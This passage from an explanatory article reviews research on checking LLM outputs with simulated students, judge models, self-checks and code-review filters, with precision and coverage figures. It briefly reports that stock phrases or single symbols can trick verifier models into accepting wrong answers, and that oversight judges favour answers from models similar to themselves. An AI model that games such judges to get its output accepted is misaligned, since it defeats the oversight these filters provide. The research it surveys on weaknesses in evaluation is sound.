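| Single judge | 80% | 76% | 88% |
| Tutor | 93% | 91% | 88% |
| Simulated students | 83% | 74% | 99% |
| All of PyTaskSyn | 96% | 92% | 98% |

The tutor was good at catching exercises that did not need the requested concepts and tests that were faulty. It did little to improve comprehensibility, probably because it could read the tests and infer requirements missing from the description. The simulated students could not see the tests, so they failed when the description was incomplete. They could not check whether an exercise needed the requested concepts, because they were not given those concepts.

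The single judge was a model that assessed the tests, fit and clarity of each exercise without trying to solve it. Of the exercises it accepted, 58% were good overall, compared with 53% when the only check was the generator's own solution. Simulated students without a tutor reached 62%, also a modest gain, while the full system reached 87%. These results suggest that solving an exercise is a better check than reading it. However, the full system also ran 21 models on each exercise, and its tutor gave a judgement as well as a solution, so solving may not explain the whole gain.

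Nguyen and colleagues then ran two small studies with the same ten tutors and graduate students, who averaged almost seven years of Python experience. In the first, participants solved exercises from PyTaskSyn, a human expert and a website without knowing which was which. They rated PyTaskSyn's exercises almost as clear as the expert's (0.90 against 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1) and slightly less interesting (0.65 against 0.72). Each PyTaskSyn exercise took 1.3 minutes to produce and cost about 13 cents, while the expert took 25 minutes per exercise.

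Participants solved all of PyTaskSyn's exercises but only 84% of the expert's, and they rated PyTaskSyn's as easier. Requiring half the simulated students to succeed may favour easy exercises, because most of them can fail a hard exercise as well as a badly described one. The researchers did not test whether this requirement affects difficulty. In the second study, participants chose the topics. PyTaskSyn supplied 50 exercises in response to 54 requests, and participants solved 90% of them.

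### Help that gives too much away

A simulated user's success shows that an output was useful for completing the task. In education this can be misleading, because a hint that gives the answer helps the student complete the task but teaches little. GPT4Hints-GPT3.5Val cannot filter out such hints, because its simulated students read an explanation that already contains the fix and would make the same repairs even if the hint included the corrected line of code. Only the human raters checked whether hints revealed too much.

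Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, showed that leaking the answer can be the best strategy for passing such a test. They gave models examples of a text classifier's decisions with explanations, then had them predict its decisions on new texts. In some experiments they replaced category names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", so the models would have to learn from the explanations. A control explanation that only revealed the real name behind each label outscored every genuine concept-based explanation method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

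The evaluation in *DebugTA* (Fu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) includes a check for leaked solutions. DebugTA looks up a correct solution similar to the student's program and uses it to suggest changes. StuBot, a simulated student running on GPT-4o-mini, applies the suggestions, and tests score the result. If the final program is too similar to the correct solution and different enough from the student's original, it counts as copied and scores zero. StuBot is used to evaluate the system as a whole and is not used to select which suggestions to release.

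On the easiest of three datasets, DebugTA, which uses the check, caused copying in 5.6% of cases, compared with 19.4% for a GPT-4o-mini teacher that received the correct solution directly. Even after the penalty for copying, 94.4% of DebugTA's repaired programs passed every test, compared with 68.5% for the simpler teacher.

A release filter could include the same check, but it would catch only one kind of leak. If a hint dictates a one-character fix, the program stays close to the student's original, so the check would not count it as copying. To detect that leak, a system would have to examine the wording of the hint.

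### How far simulated students resemble real ones

The hint system's prompts ask GPT-3.5 to help repair a program, without telling it to behave like a beginner. The test therefore shows whether GPT-3.5 can use an explanation, not whether a novice could.

Fu and colleagues compared StuBot with two people, a doctoral student in computer science and a beginner in C++. All three applied the same suggestions to eight programs. StuBot's programs passed 46% of the tests, the beginner's 44% and the doctoral student's 71%. The beginner relied entirely on the suggestions, while the doctoral student added some independent reasoning. The close match between StuBot and the beginner is encouraging, but results from one beginner may not hold for beginners in general.

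More recent models may be worse stand-ins for users, because they can often do the task without help. Poché and colleagues found that models could predict many of a classifier's decisions from the category names alone, with no examples or explanations. Explanations helped three of the four models they tested only slightly, and did not help the fourth. The gains were clearest on the hardest dataset, where the models had more to learn. A hint filter would have a similar problem if its simulated students could already repair almost every program, because even an excellent explanation could hardly increase their success. This is one reason to use a weaker model as the student.

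Asking a strong model to play a weak student does not reliably solve the problem. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models simulated students with particular misconceptions and received feedback that addressed either the assigned misconception or a different one on the same topic. The models responded almost identically to both, because they tended to drop the misconception and solve the problem afresh. Such a simulated student could approve a hint about the wrong bug, which a filter should stop.

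*Teaching Language Models How to Code Like Learners* (2026) found similar behaviour in programming. When researchers prompted GPT-5-mini to continue a student's series of attempts, it often wrote a fully correct program at once. Smaller models trained on real students' work were more realistic. *StudentSim* (2026) also trains a separate simulator for each learner on real learners' records. It cites research showing that simulated and real students differ in how often they solve problems and in the errors they make. Training on student data might produce better validators, but a simulator that imitates students' mistakes must also respond to good and bad help as students do.

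Models are also poor at predicting what learners will think of feedback. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) compared models' predictions with 321 Japanese high school students' ratings of feedback on biology questions. GPT-5 was moderately good at predicting which kinds of feedback the group would rate highly (a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). When predicting individual students' ratings, many models reached a correlation of only about 0.1. The best model reached 0.48 when the prompt included six of the same student's other ratings. The models tended to overrate very detailed feedback and feedback full of symbols, so a filter based on such predictions might favour hints that students find hard to read.

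### What real students found unhelpful

Real students often find hints unhelpful even when experts judge them good. In *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints*, Phung, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 hints to students in a data science course, who rated 139 of them. Experts later applied the same four-part rubric as in the earlier hint study and judged 105 of these hints good, but students had found 37 of those 105 unhelpful.

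In ten of the 37 cases, the student seemed to want more detail than the experts thought appropriate, and a filter should not necessarily defer to the student there. In another eight, the hint did not address what the student was worried about. For example, one student's program loaded a single Excel file when the exercise required all the files in a folder. The hint was a question about whether the file path was correct, but the student had written that they had trouble combining the sheets. In four other cases, the hint added nothing to the earlier hints.

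The simulated students in GPT4Hints-GPT3.5Val would have had little chance of catching these problems. Their prompt contains the exercise, the faulty program and the explanation, but not the student's question or earlier hints. An explanation that repeats an earlier hint could still help GPT-3.5 fix the program, since each run starts without that hint. Developers could add the student's comments and earlier hints to the prompt. But a test suite can check only the finished program, so the simulated student would have to judge whether the new hint was relevant to those comments and hints.

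The same research group later deployed hint generators without simulated students in two courses. In the study of 139 hints, GPT-4 repaired the program and then wrote the hint, with no further check. Phung, Brooks and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, used GPT-4o in a course with 82 students, who could ask an instructor for help if a hint was unhelpful. The students rated 22% of all 673 hints as unhelpful, and 26% of the debugging hints. Neither study shows how many of the unhelpful hints a simulated student would have stopped.

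Other recent classroom results suggest that filtering may matter more for some kinds of help than others. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), which covered 6,693 submissions from 215 students, 92.5% of the written hints were helpful but only 66% of the generated test cases were valid. A perfect filter could raise the precision of the hints by at most 7.5 percentage points, compared with 34 points for the test cases. But even valid test cases did not reduce how many further submissions students made. The researchers suggest that beginners lacked the debugging skills to learn from an example of their program failing. A capable model could use the same example to repair the program, so a simulated student might approve help that many real students could not use.

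## Asking a second model for a verdict

Simulated users can check an output only if using it leads to a result that a program can score, and many outputs lead to no such result. A simpler check, which works on any text, is to have a second model read the output and state whether it is valid. Researchers usually call this second model a judge.

To test judge models on programming feedback, Jain and colleagues gave each one the exercise, the student's faulty program, its test results, the generator's repaired version and the feedback. They prompted the judge to list the student's mistakes, compare them with the repair, and label each piece of feedback "valid" or "invalid" with a short reason.

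A judge needs no test suite for the output, and it can assess qualities that a usage test misses, such as whether a hint gives too much away. But nothing outside the model confirms its verdict. If a simulated student misunderstands a program, its repair will probably fail the tests, but no test catches a judge's misunderstanding before its verdict reaches the filter. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, reports an extreme case in which single symbols or stock phrases for opening an argument raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

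### How little a lenient judge filters

Most of the 14 models that Jain and colleagues tested accepted nearly all the valid feedback but also at least three quarters of the invalid feedback. Six generators had produced the feedback, and human experts had labelled it. About four fifths of the invalid items were incorrect suggestions, and the rest referred to code that was not in the student's program. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%).

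The precision formula shows how these judges would perform as filters. The table assumes 1,000 outputs, of which either 92.5% (roughly the rate in the study) or 50% are good.

| Judge | Good rate | Coverage | Precision | Good outputs withheld | Bad outputs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical (*t* = 96%, *f* = 75%) | 92.5% | 94.4% | 94.0% | 37 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% | 81.0% | 95.7% | 150 | 40 |
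| Typical | 50% | 85.5% | 56.1% | 20 | 125 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 65.2% | 64.3% | 81 | 268 |

At the higher good rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro stops about twice as many bad outputs as the typical judge but withholds four times as many good ones. At the lower good rate, more than a third of the outputs it releases are still bad. Its *t*/*f* is 1.8 and the typical judge's is 1.3, but 95% precision at that rate requires 19. Combining the models' verdicts could bring only a limited improvement, because 26% of the invalid items passed all 14 models' checks.

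The judges also failed to return a usable verdict on 9.7% of items, often because they did not reproduce the feedback or its line number correctly. A filter needs a rule for such cases. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes a filter that deletes code review comments if the code contradicts them. If the system cannot parse the model's response, it keeps all the comments, which protects coverage but lets through any bad ones.

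A judge's leniency is easier to correct when the aim is only to estimate what share of a generator's outputs are good. The worst single judge's estimate of this share was off by 17.6 percentage points. Using human labels for five generators, Jain and colleagues' method reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. But the method corrects only the overall estimate and does not identify which outputs are bad, so it cannot make a lenient judge into a good filter.

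### Are newer judges still lenient?

The judges in that study are now old. Newer models are still lenient on some tasks, but on others they are too strict.

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on pairs of sentences from a grammar benchmark, where one sentence in each pair is supposed to be more acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs, and no majority supported the benchmark's answer for 19 of them. When choosing between the sentences, the models agreed with the human majority on 94 to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9 to 20% of the disputed pairs, while a single person caught 47%. Agreement, like accuracy, could be high despite this weakness because most pairs were sound.

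These rates are imprecise because they come from only 19 disputed pairs. In a larger set of 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, 112 were disputed, and the models did almost as well as one person (38 to 46%, compared with 50%). Tang and Qu also showed the models the benchmark's answer and asked whether native speakers would agree, which is closer to what a filter does. The models then caught 28 to 40% of the disputed English pairs, but a larger share of their objections were mistaken.

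A judge can also be too lenient because its ratings measure the wrong thing. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested judges on explanations of why a system had denied a request. The denials had several reasons, so an explanation could give a true one without telling the requester enough to succeed. Three judges rated the reasons as correct (4 or 5 out of 5) in 84 to 89% of explanations. But in random pairs of one explanation that would lead to a successful request and one that wouldn't, the ratings ranked the successful one higher only 56 to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

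The judges also rated whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed. The figure for that question was 97% for GPT-6 Luna and 92% for Gemma-4-31B, but only 67% for Qwen3.8-27B. A strong judge can therefore provide some of the benefit of a usage test by predicting what would happen if someone followed the advice. But an exact check of the outcomes was needed to show which judges could make that prediction.

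Models that judge code often make the opposite mistake and reject correct work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test by Mahmud (2026) in which 12 current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs. Eleven of them accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. If half of all designs were correct, a judge that accepted 3.5% of the buggy designs and rejected 59% of the correct ones would have 92% precision but only 22% coverage.

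*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found the same strictness in an older model. When asked for a verdict and an explanation, GPT-4o accepted none of the incorrect programs for a set of short Python tasks but rejected 58.5% of the correct ones. The kind of task may explain part of the difference, because a bug in a program conflicts with a stated requirement, while bad advice about a bug can sound plausible to a model that has not found the bug.

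Models also differ in the kind of errors they make on the same task. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), each model gave about 250 verdicts using the same basic prompt. All 13 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's wrong verdicts were too lenient, compared with one of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

Developers need a judge's false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, to know how lenient a filter will be. The share of the judge's errors that are lenient is not enough, because it also depends on how many of the answers were wrong. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60 to 65% of the errors made by its three best small judges were acceptances of wrong answers. A judge equally likely to misjudge right and wrong answers would produce the same share if 60 to 65% of the answers were wrong.

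The share of wrong answers that a judge accepts can rise when the generator is stronger, as with citation checks and software tests. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models tend to carry an early mistake consistently through the rest of a solution, so the reasoning looks sound. A judge that checks for consistency may miss the mistake, but an independent calculation could expose it.

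### When a model checks its own answer

The easiest judge to set up is the generator itself. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* tested this on multiple-choice questions with five open models of up to about 8 billion parameters. After a model chose an answer, a second prompt asked it whether the answer was correct. The probability it gave to "True" rather than "False" became its confidence score. The paper mainly compared this score with the model's original confidence, based on the average probability of the words in its answer.

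The self-check worked best for Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. The model's error rate was 39.8% before filtering. At 80% coverage, it fell to 36.9% with the original confidence and 27.1% with the self-check, so about 91% of the answers withheld by the self-check were wrong, compared with 51% of those withheld using the original confidence. With errors limited to 10%, the model could answer 46% of questions using the self-check and less than 1% using the original confidence.

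A second score, the total probability of an answer without adjusting for its length, had an even lower error rate at 80% coverage (23.5%) and required no extra call to the model. But the model also used this score to choose its answers, so part of the advantage probably came from better answers. The self-check ranked right answers above wrong ones more often (89% of the time, compared with 75%) and had a lower error rate at 50% coverage (12.1%, compared with 14.8%).

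Self-checking was much less reliable on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Qwen-7B's error rate at 80% coverage fell only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and the total-probability score again did better, at 37.5%. TinyLlama-1.1B gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 36% of the time, so withholding its least confident answers would have been worse than withholding answers at random. This may be because a model can detect a slip in its reasoning but will repeat a false belief when asked to check it. The experiment does not establish this, because the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

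### Questioning the generator before the verdict

A judge can request more evidence before it decides. *Trust but Verify* proposes a protocol in which the generator gives an answer and supports it with three to five claims that the validator can check separately. The validator then accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. After a challenge, the generator must defend that claim and may change its answer. If the validator has not decided by its twelfth turn, the answer counts as rejected. The system releases an answer only if the validator accepts it and the generator never changed it.

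The researchers tested the protocol on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. The published percentages also make it possible to work out *t* and *f*:

| Generator and validator | Correct before filtering | Coverage | Precision | *t* | *f* | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 76.8% | 77% | 84.2% | 84% | 52% | about 3 |
| Same pair, stricter prompt | 79.8% | 65% | 89.9% | 73% | 33% | about 6 |
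| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 77.8% | 43% | 97.6% | 54% | 5% | about 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 94.4% | 57% | 97.3% | 58% | 27% | about 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5-pro, with retries | 92.9% | 75% | 97.3% | 78% | 29% | about 29 |

The GPT pair filtered best, with a *t*/*f* of about 12, although it withheld almost half of the correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro with Flash-Lite had nearly the same precision, but mainly because the generator was already right 94.4% of the time. That filter withheld 78 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. Replacing Flash-Lite with GPT-5.5-pro and allowing up to six attempts raised coverage by 18 percentage points at the same precision but took about seven times as many calls.

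Questioning was not clearly better than a simpler method, which sampled eight answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and released an answer only when all eight agreed. The simpler method had 91.5% precision at 72% coverage. This was better on both measures than the stricter version of the protocol, but it took eight calls instead of about six. The two methods made different mistakes, though. The stricter protocol withheld eight of the 12 wrong answers on which all eight samples agreed, and precision was 96.3% on the 107 questions that passed both checks.

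The results also varied between runs. The paper's appendix reports another run of the standard protocol on the same questions, with 93.5% precision at 54.5% coverage. The precision and coverage from one run are therefore a weak basis for predicting how a deployed filter would perform.

On harder questions, the filter could lower precision. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Sonnet 4.6 answered 20.1% of questions correctly, but only 15.2% of the answers that Haiku 4.5 accepted were correct. The researchers suggest that Haiku lacked the knowledge to dispute answers to the hardest questions and so accepted them. By contrast, using Gemini 3.1 Pro to filter GPT-5.5's answers raised precision from 45.6% to 59.0%, at 52% coverage.

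### Filters on automated code review

Several companies use verdict filters in automated code review, where a model comments on programmers' changes. Programmers tend to ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms, so these companies accept lower coverage in return for higher precision.

*BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu et al., 2025) describes a system at ByteDance with two fine-tuned models. RuleChecker writes comments on code based on 219 rules, and ReviewFilter decides whether to keep each comment. One of RuleChecker's comments was an instruction to remove an underscore from a variable name that had none. Further training of RuleChecker did not eliminate enough of these errors, so the researchers added ReviewFilter.

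On 1,397 test cases, ReviewFilter raised precision from 57.0% to 65.6%. The share of known problems that the system found fell from 45.5% to 39.8%, so the filter kept about 87% of the correct comments. By the odds formula, it also kept about 61% of the incorrect ones. These figures are approximate. The same paper elsewhere gives precision as 54.5% before filtering and 67.1% after. The model from which ByteDance built both RuleChecker and ReviewFilter also decided whether each comment matched the known problem.

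Training the filter to explain its verdicts made it stricter and better at telling correct comments from incorrect ones. On another 400 comments, half of them correct, a version trained to give only "yes" or "no" accepted 77.5% of the correct comments and 45% of the incorrect ones. A version trained to give its verdict first and then its reasons accepted 69% and 20.5%. Adding the reasons raised *t*/*f* from 1.7 to 3.4 and precision from 63.3% to 77.1%. In use, this version can stop after generating the verdict, so it was just as fast, at 1.7 seconds per comment. A version that reasoned before giving its verdict took 31 seconds.

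In daily use, where people checked a sample of comments, RuleChecker's precision reached 62.6% and the filtered output peaked at 75%. But in a survey of 137 users, 12.4% complained of correct but unnecessary comments, slightly more than the 10.9% who complained of incorrect ones. ByteDance therefore also tracks how often programmers change the lines a comment refers to, and drops rules whose comments programmers rarely act on.

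Uber's filter is also meant to judge usefulness. *uReview* (Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025) describes a second prompt that scores each comment, with separate thresholds for different programming languages and types of comment. Another step removes categories of comment that programmers have disliked in the past, such as remarks on style. Engineers who rated the comments marked 75% of them as useful, and programmers addressed about 65% in the same set of changes. Uber did not publish these figures for unfiltered comments, so we cannot tell how much the filter contributed.

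Such checks can be cheap. *HalluJudge* (2026) tested a judge on Atlassian's software projects. Checking a comment for claims that the code does not support cost $0.009 on average, and the judge's verdicts matched developers' preferences 67% of the time.

OpenAI's code reviewer judges the generated code itself, although it advises programmers instead of withholding the code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reviewer found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run code than when it saw only the proposed change. Running the code gives the reviewer some outside evidence, which a bare verdict lacks. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a further change, compared with 53% of its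 comments on changes written by people.

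## Choosing the model that does the checking

The best available model does not always make the best validator. In the hint study, Phung and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with the stronger GPT-4 as the simulated student and left the rest of the system unchanged. The table shows precision, with coverage in brackets. It also extends the earlier comparison between testing the explanation and testing the hint to all three sets of programs:

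| Simulated student | Algorithms | Regular expressions | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no filter) | 82.0% (100%) | 91.7% (100%) | 93.3% (100%) |
| GPT-3.5 with explanation | 94.7% (76.0%) | 97.6% (87.5%) | 95.5% (73.3%) |
| GPT-4 with explanation | 84.8% (92.0%) | 93.5% (95.8%) | 93.1% (96.7%) |
| GPT-3.5 with hint | 89.3% (56.0%) | 93.5% (95.8%) | 95.0% (66.7%) |

Using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 as the student raised coverage on all three sets of programs but lowered precision. Over all 79 programs, the system released 75 hints, of which about 68 were good, for a precision of 91%. Precision was 96% with GPT-3.5 and 89% with no filter, so GPT-4 hardly filtered the hints.

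The researchers noticed that GPT-4 tended to repair the program correctly even when the explanation was wrong. Its success was therefore poor evidence that the explanation was any good. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a system releases an explanation if at least five of ten independent repairs succeed:

| Student | Success with a good explanation | Success with a bad one | *t* | *f* |
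|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 10% | 15% | 0.2% |
| Middling | 70% | 20% | 95% | 3% |
| Strong | 95% | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The strong student approves nearly everything. The weak one lets almost no bad explanations through, but it blocks 85% of the good ones because it can't use them. The most useful student usually needs the explanation and can usually follow it.

Both students in the 2023 study used the same threshold rule, and a stricter rule might have made GPT-4 a better filter at lower coverage. GPT-4 had also written the explanations, so the researchers made the student stronger and matched it to the generator at the same time. Later research suggests that both changes can weaken a filter.

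Testing the hint instead of the explanation also mostly gave worse results. Over all 79 programs, the system released about 53 good hints and 4 bad ones, compared with 59.5 and 2.5 when GPT-3.5 read the more detailed explanation. On the regular expression exercise, however, testing the hint raised coverage, although it lowered precision.

### Does a weak model behave like a learner?

GPT-3.5 was useful as a simulated student, although models generally imitate real students poorly. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 on reading comprehension questions. They told each model to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old, who might get some answers wrong. The pupils averaged 69%, while the models averaged between 96% and 99%.

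More capable models were less realistic. GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and in both cases the higher score was further from the pupils'. Random guessing averaged only 38%, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this problem the competence paradox in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*. Developers train a model to be broadly capable and then ask it to act as someone who knows only part of a subject. The model retains the rest of its knowledge, so its mistakes may be superficial changes to an expert's answer rather than the consistent errors that a misconception would produce.

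Including the earlier conversation can make the problem worse. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied transcripts of teachers practising on simulated pupils with assigned misconceptions. When a simulated pupil departed from its profile, it usually showed too much knowledge. The researchers then gave several models the questions that had led to these lapses. On a subtraction task, GPT-5.3-chat departed from its profile 62% of the time when it saw only the question, and 70 to 90% when it also saw the earlier conversation.

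In this study, more capable models generally broke their profiles less often, which seems to contradict the reading test. The instructions may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues specified what each pupil knew and got wrong, and a more capable model may follow such a profile better, whereas Balog and Bakken's prompt did not say which questions a typical pupil would miss. The questions in the repeat test also came from GPT-5.3-chat's failures, which puts that model at a disadvantage in the comparison. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason did not consistently help.

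Choosing a small model does not solve the problem of overestimating students either. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) used recordings of ten students talking through chemistry problems. The students spoke in fragments, but when GPT-4.1 continued from a student who had said only "Two atoms", it worked through the whole problem. GPT-4.1's estimates of the probability that the student would get the next step right averaged 69%, and those of WizardLM-2-7B, a much smaller model, averaged 82%. The true rate was about 36%.

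Limiting what a model can see may work better than telling it to act like a child. Balog and Bakken had models extract a limited number of statements from each text and then answer from those statements alone, to imitate a young reader's working memory. This brought the models' scores closer to the pupils'. PyTaskSyn similarly hides an exercise's tests from its simulated students.

### When a validator needs to be realistic

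A validator can often separate good outputs from bad ones without behaving like a person. If an explanation attributes a bug to the wrong line of code, a model that follows it will probably produce a faulty program, whether or not a beginner would make the same mistake. The validator does need to behave like a person when the quality of an output depends on how people react to it. For example, a filter meant to stop hints that are too difficult for beginners needs a model playing the student that has difficulty with the same hints.

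*StudentSim* measures realism and the ability to use help separately. Fidelity is how well a simulator reproduces a particular student's answers, and responsiveness is how readily it moves to the correct answer after guidance from a tutor. In chess, the scores were:

| Simulator | Fidelity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Maia2, a model trained to predict human moves | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted to play the student | 0.23 | 0.72 |
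| StudentSim, trained on students' records | 0.51 | 0.91 |

Maia2 imitates players fairly well but cannot read advice, so it could not check a hint. GPT-5.4 can use advice but imitates players poorly. When a chess tutor was trained with StudentSim's reactions as the reward, experts rated it as more accurate and more personalized than a tutor trained on GPT-5.4's reactions. Realism seems to have been worth the effort there because the tutor had to suit individual players.

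StudentSim's responsiveness of 0.91 does not show that it would make a good filter. All the guidance in that test led towards the correct answer, so the score is closer to a true acceptance rate. A simulator that followed any advice, good or bad, could score as high. A filter's developer would also need to know how often the simulator succeeds after bad advice.

### Judges need more skill

A model that reads an output and gives a verdict usually does better if it can solve the problem, because it has to find the error itself. *Variation in Verification* tested 15 models as both generators and judges. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving the problems were also better at judging answers. On easy problems, extra ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only above a certain level.

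As problems became harder, the judges' true acceptance rate fell, meaning they rejected more correct answers, but their ability to catch wrong answers showed no clear trend. A filter with a fixed judge may therefore lose most of its coverage on the hardest requests, where people may need help most. A stronger judge does not always fix this. In some cases, the small Qwen2.5-7B could replace GPT-4o because neither improved the results much.

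How much a validator helps also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found that validators added more on mathematics and logic problems than on questions of fact. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, because checking it only requires looking for repeated numbers. Checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as supplying it, so a validator of factual answers needs to know things that the generator does not.

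### Errors that the generator and validator share

A validator can be skilled and still miss an error because it would have made the same one. Suppose a judge works by answering the question itself and accepting the generator's answer if the two match. It accepts a wrong answer only when it is also wrong and gives the same wrong answer:

*f* = *w* × *a*

Here *w* is the share of the generator's wrong answers for which the judge's own answer is also wrong, and *a* is how often the two wrong answers match. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured *a* for pairs of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-option multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. If *w* were 50%, *f* would be 30% at the measured rate and 17% at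 the random rate.

Pairs of models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. Accurate models also tended to share errors, even when they came from different companies. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them. A different brand name is therefore weak evidence that a validator will make different mistakes.

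Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA, which allows for the fact that two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same answer. Expected agreement is that probability if each model kept its accuracy but they made their mistakes independently. CAPA is 0 when observed and expected agreement are equal, and higher when the models' mistakes overlap more than they would by chance.

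Nine models judged other models' answers without seeing the correct ones, and all nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%). CAPA, the similarity measure, also tended to rise with capability, so upgrading both the generator and the validator could make their errors overlap more.

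Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in filtering. Validators accepted more wrong answers when their solutions were more similar to the generator's, even when the two models came from different families. Validators from another family improved precision most, and models checking their own answers improved it least. Training models to reason widened this gap. One possible reason is that such models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves little for a second check by the same model to find. Qwen3 models checked their work in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1 to 2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

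Hiding the generator's answer from the checker does not necessarily help. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six small models questions about medical images and had each check its own answers. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. When a model retried a question it had answered wrongly, without seeing its first answer, it repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it 79% of the time.

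Asking a narrower question worked somewhat better. When the first and second answers disagreed, the researchers turned the disagreement into a question about one visible detail, then had the model answer it in a separate run that included neither earlier answer. This reversed 24% of the wrong acceptances but also 12% of the correct ones, so *t*/*f* rose by only about 15%.

### Do models prefer their own work?

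Some researchers suspect that models also favour their own text because it is their own. Jin and colleagues had six models judge one another's wrong answers and their own, with the source hidden. After they adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each generator's errors were, the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself. A judge that accepted half of other models' errors would therefore accept 70 to 90% of its own.

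The bias can appear even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether programs would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was the most accurate, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but its false acceptance rate was 20 times as high for its own programs as for those of unrelated models. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and below 1 for two judges. GPT-5's ratio shows that it was much worse at judging its own programs than other models', but not that it judged its own leniently, because a large ratio can come from a small number of errors.

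*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for why judges seem to prefer their own answers. A model gives wrong answers to questions it finds hard, and it will be unsure how to judge any answer to those questions. The researchers repeated four earlier experiments in which judges chose between two answers, but replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. This control accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference on average, and in half of the experiments the remainder was not statistically significant.

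Pombal and colleagues tried to rule out difficulty as an explanation. They grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges were right about them, and GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. But a program that is easy for most judges may be hard for GPT-5, so this control is weaker than using another model's wrong answer to the same question.

A false acceptance does the same harm whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If a judge favours its own text, almost any other model would be an improvement, but if it cannot tell which answers are right, the developer needs a judge that can handle the questions the generator gets wrong. Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer is unlikely to help much in either case. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that judges favoured their own answers when names were hidden,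 and did so slightly less when names were shown.

Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. If *k* judges have an average correlation *r* between their errors, they provide about as much evidence as this number of independent judges:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

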